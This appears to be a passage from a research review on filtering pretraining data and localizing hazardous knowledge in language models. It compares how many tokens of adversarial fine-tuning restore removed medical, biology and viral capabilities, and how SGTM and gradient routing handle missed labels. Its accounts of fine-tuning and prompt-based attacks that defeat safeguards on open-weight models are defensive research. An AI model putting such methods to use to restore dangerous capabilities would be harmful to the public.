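An attacker who downloads an open-weight model could try to teach it the subject its developer filtered out. Researchers imitate this with *adversarial fine-tuning*, which is further training on forget-domain text to restore a removed capability. This tests how well a filter's protection would hold up after release and gives a second measure of how much forget-domain text a filtered model needs to gain the capability, alongside experiments that let some of that text through during pretraining.

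The test usually compares a filtered model with an unfiltered twin that differs only in its pretraining data. Researchers measure the twin's loss on forget-domain text that neither model has seen. They then fine-tune the filtered model on other text from the same domain and count the tokens needed until its loss on the unseen text matches the twin's.

The counts differ by a factor of almost a thousand:

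| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Fine-tuning text | Forget-domain tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion | Medical papers | 0.10 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1 billion | Medical papers | 2.09 million |
| Shilov and colleagues, narrow filter | 254 million | Wikipedia biology articles | 85 million |
| Shilov and colleagues, broad filter | 254 million | Wikipedia biology articles | 92 million |
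| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology papers | Tested up to 305 million |

O'Brien and colleagues tracked scores on biology questions and did not look for the point where two losses match, so their 305 million tokens is the amount of fine-tuning text they tried, not the amount needed to restore the capability.

### Two or three steps of medical papers

Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages after removing the documents that a classifier rated most medical, which made up 20% of all tokens. This threshold caught 99% of the medical documents in a labeled test set, with a precision of 45%. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, using 40,960 tokens per step. The billion-parameter model matched its unfiltered twin after 0.10 million tokens, or two or three steps, and a model with 113 million parameters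 needed 0.13 million.

The paper's own method, DETER, adds suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This adds about 2% to the computation. With suppression, the billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million fine-tuning tokens to match its twin, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, suppression increased the number of tokens needed only threefold. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

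The model learns from missed documents in ordinary training, and the suppression steps never use them, so suppression helps only if its effects spread to other medical text. The effects did spread to some extent. Although the suppressed set covered about half of the medical documents, the models also got worse at predicting PubMed papers and the answers to medical exam questions. In 113-million-parameter models, suppression slowed recovery even when the researchers filtered nothing out of ordinary training, as if the classifier had missed every document. Combining suppression with filtering gave more protection for the same loss of general ability.

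### Style or knowledge

The 0.10 million figure is less alarming than it sounds because the filtered model's loss on PubMed papers was only 0.21 higher than its twin's to begin with. Some of that gap probably came from the way research papers are written, with their abstracts, citations and statistics. The twin had learned medicine mainly from web pages, whereas fine-tuning trained the filtered model on the same kind of text used in the test.

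Glarou and Jaggi checked for this by also measuring each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model with 521 million parameters had a loss on these answers 1.37 higher than its twin's. After 0.12 million tokens of fine-tuning, its loss on PubMed papers matched the twin's, but its loss on the answers was 1.54 higher. It typically gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the twin did. The two smaller models also got slightly worse at the questions. The fine-tuning apparently taught the models the style of medical papers, but no medicine that lowered their loss on the answers.

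Suppression seems to have had a more lasting effect on knowledge. The researchers continued fine-tuning the billion-parameter models to 16 million tokens, well past the point where their PubMed losses matched. The suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

Shilov and colleagues set a harder target. Their twin had trained on Wikipedia biology articles, and the test used other Wikipedia biology articles. The filtered models already knew Wikipedia's style from articles on other subjects, so they mostly lacked knowledge of biology. The corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, and the batch size and number of steps imply that the twin went through them about 1.4 times, reading roughly 190 million tokens in total. With the narrow filter, which removed only articles labeled as biology, the filtered model needed 85 million tokens of fine-tuning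 to match the twin, nearly half as many as the twin had read.

A comparison with unlearning helps show how much of this was new learning. The researchers also suppressed the unfiltered twin's biology knowledge with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a subject. The suppressed model needed only 13 million biology tokens to return to the twin's original loss, 72 million fewer than the filtered model needed. Because the suppressed model had already been trained on biology and the filtered model had not, this difference is a rough measure of how much biology the filtered model had to learn from scratch.

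### Filter strength and training settings

The amount of text a filter removes explains little of the spread. Shilov and colleagues' broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, but this raised the count only from 85 million to 92 million. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed a fifth of the corpus, compared with 3.7% for the narrow Wikipedia filter, yet their model caught up far sooner.

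Whether a filter catches passages inside harmless documents matters more. Rathi and Radford ran the same kind of test on models with 1.8 billion parameters. Recovery took nearly nine times as much text when the filter replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder as when it removed whole documents. Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller advantage, about twofold, at one billion parameters. In both sets of experiments, larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning text relative to the amount used in pretraining.

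The attacker's settings can also change how much text is needed. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. A rate that is too low slows learning, and one that is too high can make training unstable. Rathi and Radford chose the rate that restored each model in the fewest steps, and Glarou and Jaggi did the same. For every model, the next higher and lower rates that Glarou and Jaggi tried were slower or never reached the target. Filtered models with 113 million parameters needed 0.13 million tokens with one optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter changes, and 0.27 million with another.

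Batch size limits how small a token count an experiment can report. Each step in the Wikipedia experiment used about 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice the total that restored Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model. The gap between the two experiments is about 850-fold in tokens but only about 130-fold in steps.

### Hazardous biology after 305 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to a realistic attack. They fine-tuned their filtered models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, twice over, for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that relied on safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

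The exposure counts from the fact-learning experiments may explain why so much text had so little effect. If only five of the papers state a detail needed for the test, two passes through the papers expose the model to it only ten times, which is probably too few for the model to learn it reliably.

The researchers acknowledge that better attacks may exist. All of their safeguards failed when they fine-tuned a model and also put a passage containing the answer in its prompt. Resistance to fine-tuning is also not reliable evidence that a model lacks the information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can be slow to recover a capability even when the information is still present.

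An attacker would need little computing power to repeat this test, since each run took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get, and note that the papers and test questions they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Those materials were a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and a dangerous collection might require scarcer expertise.

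### From tokens to documents

The 305 million tokens came from two passes over 24,453 papers, so each paper averaged about 6,200 tokens. If PubMed papers are about as long, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model matched its twin after training on the equivalent of 16 papers, and the suppressed model did so after about 340. The 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment equal nearly 14,000 papers of that length, or many more encyclopedia articles.

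The sixteen papers improved the model's predictions of medical papers but not its answers to medical questions. That makes the low number less worrying for a developer who expects a filter to miss hundreds of documents. The Wikipedia count is a better guide to how much text a model needs to learn a subject, but biology is far broader than anything a weapons filter would target, so a narrow procedure might take much less.

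### Excluded viruses in a genome model

Filtering has also failed to hold in a model trained on DNA rather than text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests on Evo 2, an open-weight model. Its developers had deliberately excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants) from its training data, including those that infect people.

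*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, summarizes a test in which a research team fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of the model on a small set of related viruses. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted the excluded kind of virus about as well as it predicted harmless sequences of a type it had seen in pretraining. The test didn't include an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, so the result doesn't show that the model recovered everything it had lost through the exclusion.

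Evo 2 contained some of the relevant information before any fine-tuning. A simple predictor trained on the model's internal activity estimated how mutations affect viruses about as well as one based on a protein model trained on unfiltered data. A few excluded sequences may have slipped into Evo 2's training data, but the model could also have learned general patterns from the other genomes there. If it learned the information that way, a filter with perfect recall would not have kept it out.

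These abilities were weak. The model's predictions of mutation effects correlated with the measured effects at only about 0.2, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse. The team tested the model's predictions of viral disease severity only on influenza A. The case therefore shows that a model can quickly regain the ability to predict excluded sequences, but gives much less evidence that it regains a dangerous skill.

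### Concentrated and scattered text

The number of fine-tuning tokens that restores a capability can't be treated as the number a filter can safely miss, as Glarou and Jaggi's figures show. If their filter's recall and precision hold for tokens as well as documents, about 9% of the corpus was medical, and the filter missed 1% of that. The billion-parameter model read about 20 billion tokens in pretraining, so it probably saw around 20 million tokens of missed medical text, 200 times the amount it later read in fine-tuning. Yet before fine-tuning, it still predicted medical papers worse than its twin trained on unfiltered data.

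The missed text made up about 0.1% of pretraining tokens and was scattered among text on thousands of other subjects, which the model also had to learn. In fine-tuning, every token came from a medical paper.

Fine-tuning also has the advantage of timing. Researchers test a model immediately after fine-tuning, before it has had time to forget the text. By the end of pretraining, a model may have forgotten much of what it learned from missed documents.

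An attacker also chooses text for its relevance. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list may have missed about 100 million tokens, roughly a third of the 305 million they used in fine-tuning. But the missed pages probably had little technical detail, while the fine-tuning papers covered the same subjects as the test.

All three differences suggest that a model needs more missed text than fine-tuning text to learn the same thing. However, Shilov and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model may learn less from text added after pretraining than from the same text included during pretraining. The amount of fine-tuning text that restores a capability therefore doesn't set a lower or upper limit on how much missed text would teach it.

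The two experiments also give very different estimates of how much scattered text a given amount of concentrated text can replace. In the Wikipedia experiment, the twin reached its loss with about 190 million scattered biology tokens, and the filtered model reached the same loss with 85 million concentrated ones, a ratio of roughly two to one. In the medical experiment, the twin was trained on about 1.9 billion medical tokens, and the filtered model caught up after 0.10 million, a ratio of about 19,000 to one. Most of the second ratio probably reflects the style of medical papers. A developer can't know in advance which ratio better fits a particular kind of weapons text.

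At 1,000 tokens each, the 200 missed documents in the earlier billion-document example contain 200,000 tokens, twice the amount that restored the medical loss. This comparison alone doesn't show that the filter failed, because the missed documents would appear about five billion tokens apart in the training data, and even the concentrated medical papers did not improve the model's answers to medical questions.

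## How parameter localization tolerates missed labels

When a filter misses a hazardous document, training on that document can change every parameter in the model. With parameter localization, the developer keeps hazardous documents in the training data but controls which parameters learn from them, and deletes those parameters after training. A missed document then matters only to the extent that the remaining parameters learned its content.

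The method changes how a model learns from each example. In the *forward pass*, the model predicts the next token. In the *backward pass*, the training program works back through the layers from the prediction error, or *loss*, and calculates a *gradient* for every parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss. Normally, every example can change every parameter, so knowledge of a subject spreads through the network and is hard to remove later.

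### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed deciding before training where a model should store a subject. For each training example, the developer gives the connections in the network a weight α, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by this weight as it crosses each connection:

gradient at v = Σ α(v, u) × (gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v, summed over every u that v feeds into

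Here v and u are points in the network, such as the outputs of two neurons, and ∂u/∂v is how much u changes when v changes. If every α is 1, training is normal. An α of 0 blocks learning through that connection, and a negative α reverses it, so updates to the parameters behind it make the network worse at the example. In practice, the researchers set α in only a few layers. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction.

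Their first test on a language model used a single word. A language model's layers pass information to each other as a long list of numbers. While training a 303-million-parameter model, the researchers let the token "California" affect only the first number in this list, across 13 of the 20 layers. This also drew related tokens to that number. After training, the tokens most closely tied to it included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not restricted in this way.

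### Forgetting trees with some labels missing

Cloud and colleagues then tested whether routing could remove a subject when many of its labels were missing. They used 400,000 children's stories written by a language model. The forget domain was any story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They trained models with 28 million parameters in three steps:

1. **Expand.** They added 64 neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers.
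2. **Route.** On tree-related tokens in labeled forget stories, the new neurons learned normally, while a weight of −0.75 pushed the original neurons in those layers the wrong way. The word "tree" got the full treatment, "bird" got a milder version, and "the" got none.
3. **Ablate.** They deleted the new neurons and repaired the damage with a few steps of training on 64 other stories.

The researchers treated unlabeled forget stories as ordinary ones. For comparison, they trained filtered models on everything except the labeled forget stories. Whenever some labels were missing, routing increased the forget loss more than filtering did, and the loss was still higher with routing after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forget stories.

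A forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gives approximate figures for these results. With half of the forget stories labeled, routing raised the loss by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct token fell by 39% with routing and 26% with filtering. With a quarter labeled, routing raised the loss by about 0.25 and filtering by about 0.15.

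Routing also made the models worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. In a story about a girl named Lily, one model wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", presumably leaving out "tree" after "big".

The higher forget loss could have come from deleting neurons, or from training that pushed the original neurons in the wrong direction. The researchers tested the first explanation by adding neurons to a control model and deleting them without any routing, which had almost no effect. They also found evidence against the second explanation, because the routed models predicted forget-story tokens worse than a perfectly filtered model did, even when those tokens had not been routed. They describe this last measurement as preliminary.

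In a larger test, on a 700-million-parameter model, they routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They deleted these neurons, repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, and briefly retrained it on two virology examples. Its loss on other virology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on web text. When they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, the increase on virology text fell only to 0.171.

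A reader of the researchers' forum post about the work, *Gradient Routing*, objected to this comparison because the repair had used varied text, while the virology retraining had repeated the same two examples, which made recovery harder. The researchers agreed and reran the test, this time retraining on the original mix of data, which included some virology. The loss on web text returned almost to its earlier level, while the virology loss stayed about 0.1 higher. The deletion had still removed something specific to virology, but less than the first test suggested.

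### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call this spread from labeled to unlabeled text *absorption*. In their proposed explanation, labeled examples first give the designated part of the network features that are useful for the whole subject. That part stays active on unlabeled examples, so the same features help predict them. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less about the subject.

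Localization could tolerate missed labels because training pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a model trained on filtered data has seen almost no Spanish and gives the correct word in a missed Spanish story a probability of 0.05, so the push is 0.95. In a localized model, the designated parameters may already encode enough Spanish to raise p to 0.8, which reduces the push to 0.2. Other things being equal, the remaining parameters would learn about a fifth as much from that word.

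If this explanation is right, absorption should fail when the designated part of the network is inactive on unlabeled examples. The researchers tested this with DEMix, an older design that gives each layer a separate expert for each domain and uses only one expert at a time. Unlabeled tree stories went through the expert for ordinary stories, which had to learn about trees while the tree expert, called the forget expert, was inactive. Whenever any labels were missing, deleting the forget expert and using the ordinary one made the model better at tree stories. The ordinary expert had trained on far more text, including all the unlabeled tree stories.

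*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* adds that the designated part must be large enough to hold the subject. If it fills up, the rest of the network will have to store what doesn't fit.

### SGTM step by step

Shilov and colleagues developed a version of gradient routing called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM) and tested it on the English and Spanish stories. Their 64-million-parameter model has 12 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 2,048 neurons in a part called the MLP, which processes the information at each token. They set aside one head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer for Spanish. These heads and neurons, with all their connections, contain about 1.2 million *designated parameters*, just under 2% of the model. The rest are *ordinary parameters*.

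The developer sorts the training data into three groups. Documents that the classifier confidently judges hazardous are labeled forget, and some that it confidently judges harmless are labeled retain. The rest stay unlabeled. With perfect labeling, Shilov and colleagues labeled all the Spanish stories and a quarter of the English ones, and left the other English stories unlabeled. To simulate a classifier's misses, they moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled group. SGTM handles the groups as follows:

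| Training example | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget (Spanish) | Normal | Set gradients of ordinary parameters to zero | Designated only |
| Unlabeled (mostly English, some missed Spanish) | Normal | Normal | Both |
| Labeled retain (English) | Set designated parameters to zero | Normal | Ordinary only |

On a labeled Spanish story, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the designated parameters change. On a labeled English story, the designated parameters are switched off, so the ordinary ones learn to work without them. This prepares the model for the final step, when the developer permanently sets the designated parameters to zero. An unlabeled story can change any parameter, so the method relies on absorption to keep knowledge from missed Spanish stories out of the ordinary ones.

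Shilov and colleagues made one exception in this experiment. They let both languages update the embeddings, which store a list of numbers for every token, because many Spanish tokens rarely appear in English. The embeddings contain about 26 million parameters and remain after the deletion, so some traces of Spanish could survive in them even if every label were correct.

The method also depends on missed documents ending up in the unlabeled group. If a classifier labeled a hazardous document harmless with high confidence, the document could go into the labeled retain group. The designated parameters would then be inactive, and training on the document would update only the ordinary ones, just as it does when a filter misses a document. Shilov and colleagues did not test this, because their labeled retain group contained no Spanish.

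A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the labeled retain group small and choosing its documents from trusted sources. Choosing the documents with the lowest hazard scores would be riskier, because a classifier can give a hazardous document a very low score.

### Where to block the gradient

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at *activations*, the numbers that neurons pass forward. SGTM instead blocks them at the parameters. A chain with two parameters shows the difference. Let an input x produce an activation h = w₁x, which then produces an output y = w₂h. If e is the gradient of the loss at y, the gradients for the two parameters are:

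gradient for w₂ = e × h

gradient for w₁ = e × w₂ × x

If the developer blocks the gradient at h, w₁ gets no update, but w₂ still gets its full update. In a language model, labeled forget text would still update the parameters that carry information out of an ordinary neuron. SGTM calculates both gradients normally and then sets both to zero, so neither parameter changes.

Blocking the error signal at h also keeps it from reaching earlier layers along that path. Designated parameters in those layers may need the signal to learn correctly, because they affect the output partly through ordinary neurons. SGTM lets the signal through and discards only the updates to ordinary parameters, so the designated parameters receive accurate gradients.

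Cloud and colleagues also applied their masks in only some layers, so the others could learn from all text. A commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* worried that earlier layers would learn the subject from error signals passing back through the designated parameters. SGTM prevents this for labeled text by freezing the ordinary parameters in every layer, but those parameters can still learn the subject from unlabeled text.

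Both changes seem to help. In the Spanish experiment, SGTM had a lower loss on English and a higher loss on Spanish than Cloud and colleagues' version, whatever share of the Spanish was unlabeled.

### Results with missed Spanish stories

With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabeled, the SGTM model ended training with almost the same Spanish loss as a perfectly filtered model. Its Spanish loss was only slightly lower with up to 20% unlabeled. At every miss rate above zero, SGTM suppressed Spanish more than a filter that missed the same stories.

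However, SGTM made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish missed, its final English loss roughly matched the filtered model's after 80% of training. A generally worse model could also be worse at Spanish, so Shilov and colleagues compared the two models at points in training with equal English loss. The SGTM model still had the higher Spanish loss, so its weaker English doesn't explain the whole difference.

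SGTM does not try to do better than a perfect filter. Its advantage appears when the filter makes mistakes.

### Where the updates go

Shilov and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of absorption. They trained an SGTM model with perfect labels, turned off all the masking, and calculated the gradients that new English and Spanish stories would produce. Because the two groups of parameters differ greatly in size, they measured each gradient relative to the parameters it would change:

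relative gradient norm = |∇θ| / |θ|

Here θ is one group of parameters, ∇θ is the gradient for that group, and the vertical bars give the overall size of each.

Spanish stories produced larger relative updates in the designated parameters than in the ordinary ones, and English stories did the opposite. The designated parameters also received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. This is the pattern expected from absorption, since the training program had no labels for directing these updates.

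The evidence for the ordinary parameters is much weaker. Spanish stories changed them almost as much as English stories did. There are far more ordinary parameters than designated ones, so even a small relative change could be large in total. If only the size of the changes mattered, the ordinary parameters should have encoded a good deal of Spanish from the missed stories, but the loss suggests that they didn't.

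Shilov and colleagues think the direction of the updates may explain this, because two updates of the same size can teach a model different things. For example, a Spanish story might mostly teach the ordinary parameters about characters and plots, which would also help with English stories. They did not measure direction, so this part of the explanation is untested.

The test also examined a model that had finished training with perfect labels, so it shows where updates go once the designated parameters have specialized, but not how quickly they specialize or whether missing labels slow this down. At the start of training, the designated parameters are no more specialized in Spanish than the ordinary ones, so they can't yet absorb anything. Missed documents from early in training may therefore leak more than later ones.

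### The leakage rate

Loss alone doesn't show how much missed text an SGTM model learned from. Shilov and colleagues therefore used the token-to-loss curve from the filtering runs to find how much Spanish text would give an ordinary model the same loss. They define the *leakage rate* as:

leakage rate = (Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens the SGTM model saw)

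A rate of 0 means no information leaked. Filtering has a rate of 1 by definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns from missed text as it does from any other text.

In one run, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, or about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on all the English and just 965,000 Spanish tokens:

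965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7%

The result can also be expressed as the recall a filter would need to do as well. A filter that let through 965,000 Spanish tokens would miss about 0.13% of the total. SGTM with 80% recall therefore suppressed Spanish about as well as a filter with 99.87% recall. In general, if the classifier used with SGTM has recall r and the leakage rate is λ:

equivalent filter recall = 1 − λ × (1 − r)

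For the 64-million-parameter model, the leakage rate stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. Even at a leakage rate of 0.02, SGTM with 60% recall would match a filter with 99.2% recall.

These figures probably make SGTM look somewhat better than it is, because the token-to-loss curve doesn't adjust for token probabilities. Some of the model's high Spanish loss after the deletion may therefore be superficial. The main comparison with filtering did include the adjustment, and SGTM still did better, so the missing adjustment can't explain all of its advantage.

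The shared embeddings could instead make the leakage from missed text look higher than it was. Labeled Spanish stories also updated these embeddings, and those updates remained after the deletion, so the 965,000-token figure may partly reflect knowledge from correctly labeled text.

The leakage rate may also differ for weapons text. At a rate of 0.7%, the 200 hazardous documents that the classifier missed in the example of a billion-document corpus would teach an SGTM model about as much as one or two documents would teach an ordinary model. However, the Spanish run still had about 574 million labeled tokens to specialize the designated parameters, while the 9,800 hazardous documents that the classifier caught would provide only about ten million, at 1,000 tokens each. Those documents might also cover many different procedures, and with so little labeled text on each, absorption could be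 much weaker.

### Larger models

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. Larger models had lower leakage rates, whatever share of the Spanish was unlabeled. The researchers contrast this with the poisoning experiments, in which a nearly constant number of documents was enough to affect models of any size. If the trend continues, a larger model trained with SGTM might not need a better classifier.

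A lower leakage rate doesn't necessarily mean that less Spanish leaks in total, though. The largest model trained on about eight times as many stories as the smallest, so with the same share of Spanish unlabeled, it saw about eight times as much missed text. Its leakage rate would have to be about an eighth of the smallest model's for the same amount of Spanish to leak.

The number of designated parameters also grew with model size, from about 110,000 in the smallest model to 1.2 million in the largest. The researchers set aside one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer in every model, but the larger models had more layers and more connections per neuron. The extra designated parameters, or the larger amount of labeled Spanish, could explain part of the fall in leakage. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from model size, and even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

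### Misses and false alarms together

Shilov and colleagues also tested false positives by training models at many combinations of recall and false positive rate, the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags. They discarded everything flagged when filtering, and trained on it as labeled forget data when using SGTM. A tenth of the English stories were always correctly labeled as retain data.

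Filtering suppressed Spanish as well as SGTM only when recall was perfect. At lower recall, SGTM generally had a much higher Spanish loss, and the gap was especially large when recall was between 40% and 80%. In that range, the filter misses 20% to 60% of the Spanish stories, and the model trains on them as ordinary data.

SGTM had a higher English loss than filtering at most combinations of recall and false-positive rate. The gap was largest when the classifier had high recall and few false positives, and it shrank as the classifier got worse. A developer with an excellent classifier would therefore gain the least from SGTM and lose the most general ability.

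False positives also have drawbacks under SGTM. If the classifier wrongly flags an English story, the model learns from it only in the designated parameters, which the developer later deletes. The story also takes up some of the space meant for Spanish. But SGTM could let a developer avoid many false positives. The developer could set a higher threshold instead of lowering it to raise recall, and leave doubtful documents unlabeled so that the ordinary parameters can still learn from the harmless ones.

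### When misses are not random

In all these Spanish experiments, the researchers chose the missed stories at random. Each one closely resembled thousands of labeled stories, so the designated parameters had already been trained on most of its words. The same was true of the unlabeled tree stories. Random misses are the easiest case for absorption because the labeled examples cover most of what the missed ones contain.

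Parameter localization would face a harder test if the classifier missed every document about one procedure. The designated parameters might respond to the general subject and absorb its vocabulary, but they would have had no labeled examples of the procedure to learn from. An unlabeled document about it would still produce large prediction errors at the crucial steps, and the ordinary parameters could learn from those errors.

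In the tests with "California" and the 20 virology tokens, labeling a few words also affected other words on the same subject, which is some evidence that absorption can reach beyond the labeled examples. However, the labeled and unlabeled words often appear together in ordinary text, which probably made the unlabeled ones easier to absorb than an unfamiliar laboratory technique would be.

Cloud and colleagues also tested scarce labels in a simple navigation task, in which an agent moved around a grid and could end at either a diamond or a ghost. Only some attempts were labeled with which one the agent had reached. With labels for 5% of attempts, routing worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. The agent could see in advance whether an attempt would be labeled, so it could have learned to seek ghosts only in unlabeled attempts. Routing still separated the two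 behaviors, but the unlabeled attempts involved the same two goals as the labeled ones, so this experiment also doesn't test what happens when an entire subject is missing from the labels.

GRAM, a newer method from Roland and colleagues, also uses labels to decide which modules learn from each example. They list non-random labeling errors among the questions that still need research.

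## Localization on real text and with labels missing

The Spanish experiment tested SGTM on an easy subject. Real documents mix subjects, and real classifiers make mistakes that experimenters don't choose. Shilov and colleagues also tested SGTM under these conditions by trying to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia.

### Biology in Wikipedia

The model had 254 million parameters and trained on a corpus of 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier scores articles on 64 topics, and the researchers labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic. Articles labeled biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. SGTM treated all of these as labeled forget data, a random tenth of the other articles as labeled retain data, and the rest as unlabeled. In each of the 16 layers, the researchers set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, about four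 million parameters in total.

Giving a whole article a single topic label guarantees some errors. An article on malaria might be labeled "medicine" even if half of it describes the parasite's life cycle. The researchers didn't remove any labels on purpose, so nobody knows how much biology the labels missed.

The researchers compared SGTM with the two filters from their fine-tuning tests, a narrow one for biology alone and a broad one that also covered neighboring subjects. SGTM ended with a higher biology loss than either filter. Its biology loss was also higher when they compared the models at points in training with equal loss on other subjects, so a generally weaker model doesn't explain the difference. The increase came from a wide range of biology tokens rather than a few extreme ones.

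The neighboring subjects provide the best evidence that SGTM tolerated the labeling errors. The SGTM model trained on all the articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, and it predicted such text better than the broad filter's model, which had seen none of them. Yet the SGTM model was worse at biology than both filtered models. The designated parameters had apparently absorbed some of the biology in articles with other labels. Repeating the experiment with military articles as the forget domain produced the same overall pattern.

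However, nobody had perfect labels for this experiment, so there was no perfectly filtered model to compare with, and a leakage rate could not be calculated as it was in the Spanish experiment.

Of the five localization methods compared, only the full version of SGTM beat filtering. The original gradient routing method achieved about the same tradeoff between biology and other knowledge as the narrow filter, but it learned so slowly that its finished model was roughly comparable to the narrow filter's model after 20% of training. Two looser versions of SGTM, which let biology text update some of the ordinary parameters in each layer, had a worse tradeoff than both filters. However, all five methods used the same number of designated heads and neurons, and the weaker ones might have done better with other settings.

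### The cost in computation

Shilov and colleagues convert each loss to a compute penalty, which is one minus the compute ratio:

| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they did better than the unfiltered model. They trained for the same number of steps as the unfiltered model, so they trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology text that was removed.

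The three biology penalties look almost equal, but they correspond to slowdowns of about 20-fold, 25-fold and 100-fold. The SGTM figure is the least certain, because rounding a penalty near 99% can change the slowdown a great deal. The smallest unfiltered model trained for this conversion also used about 1.8% of the full computation, so a ratio of 1% lies outside the measured range.

The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others. Both figures compare SGTM with an unfiltered model, but a developer worried about biology would be choosing between SGTM and a filter. The narrow filter's model performed like an unfiltered model trained with 110% of the computation, and SGTM's performed like one trained with 95%, so SGTM's penalty relative to that filter was about 14%. The gap should be smaller for weapons text, because filtering would remove only a tiny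 share of the corpus and make room for little extra general text.

SGTM's largest unwanted loss was a 38% penalty in the neighboring subjects, compared with 7% for the narrow filter. A developer building a model for doctors might reject SGTM for that reason alone.

The SGTM model was poor at biology even before the researchers deleted anything, with a penalty of 85%. Labeled biology articles could update only about four million parameters, so the model never learned the subject well. Much of the suppression therefore came from confining biology to so few parameters rather than from deleting them. Its weakness in biology before deletion would be a problem for a developer who wanted to offer the complete model to trusted biologists. A looser version, with four times as many designated neurons, reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%. After deletion, its penalty was 88%, which is weaker suppression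 than either filter achieved.

### Relearning biology

In the fine-tuning test, the SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens to match the unfiltered model's biology loss, the same number as the model trained with the broad filter. If SGTM had merely hidden the biology, the model should have recovered much faster, as the model unlearned with RMU did.

A model that is worse at everything might also relearn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general loss was about the same as SGTM's. The SGTM model recovered in about as many steps as the narrow filter's model. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first, and then the two converged. The researchers infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially. So part of SGTM's lead over the filters in biology loss probably wouldn't protect against an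 attacker who can fine-tune the model.

### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM for developers who want to give different users access to different knowledge. A vetted laboratory might get a model with virology knowledge, while everyone else gets one without it. With filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each combination of knowledge areas, whereas GRAM produces them all in one training run.

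Each layer of a GRAM model has an ordinary MLP and a small extra module for each dangerous domain. The layer adds their outputs together:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, core is the ordinary MLP, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on the text determines which modules are on and which parameters learn:

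1. **General text.** The ordinary parameters make the prediction and learn from it. In a fifth of cases, a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the model performs well on general text with or without modules.
2. **Labeled text from a dangerous domain.** The ordinary parameters and that domain's module predict together. The module always learns, but the ordinary parameters learn only half the time.
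3. **Unlabeled text.** The ordinary parameters and all the modules predict and learn.

After training, the developer deletes the modules that a particular user shouldn't have.

The experiments on real text used the fractions given in the first two steps. Labeled forget text never updates the ordinary parameters in SGTM, but some of it does in GRAM because this improves the rest of the model. Roland and colleagues measured the tradeoff on children's stories. The compute ratio was 0.69 on forget stories and 0.90 on general ones when labeled forget stories never updated the ordinary parameters, and rose to 0.89 and 0.97 when they always did.

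### Half the labels removed

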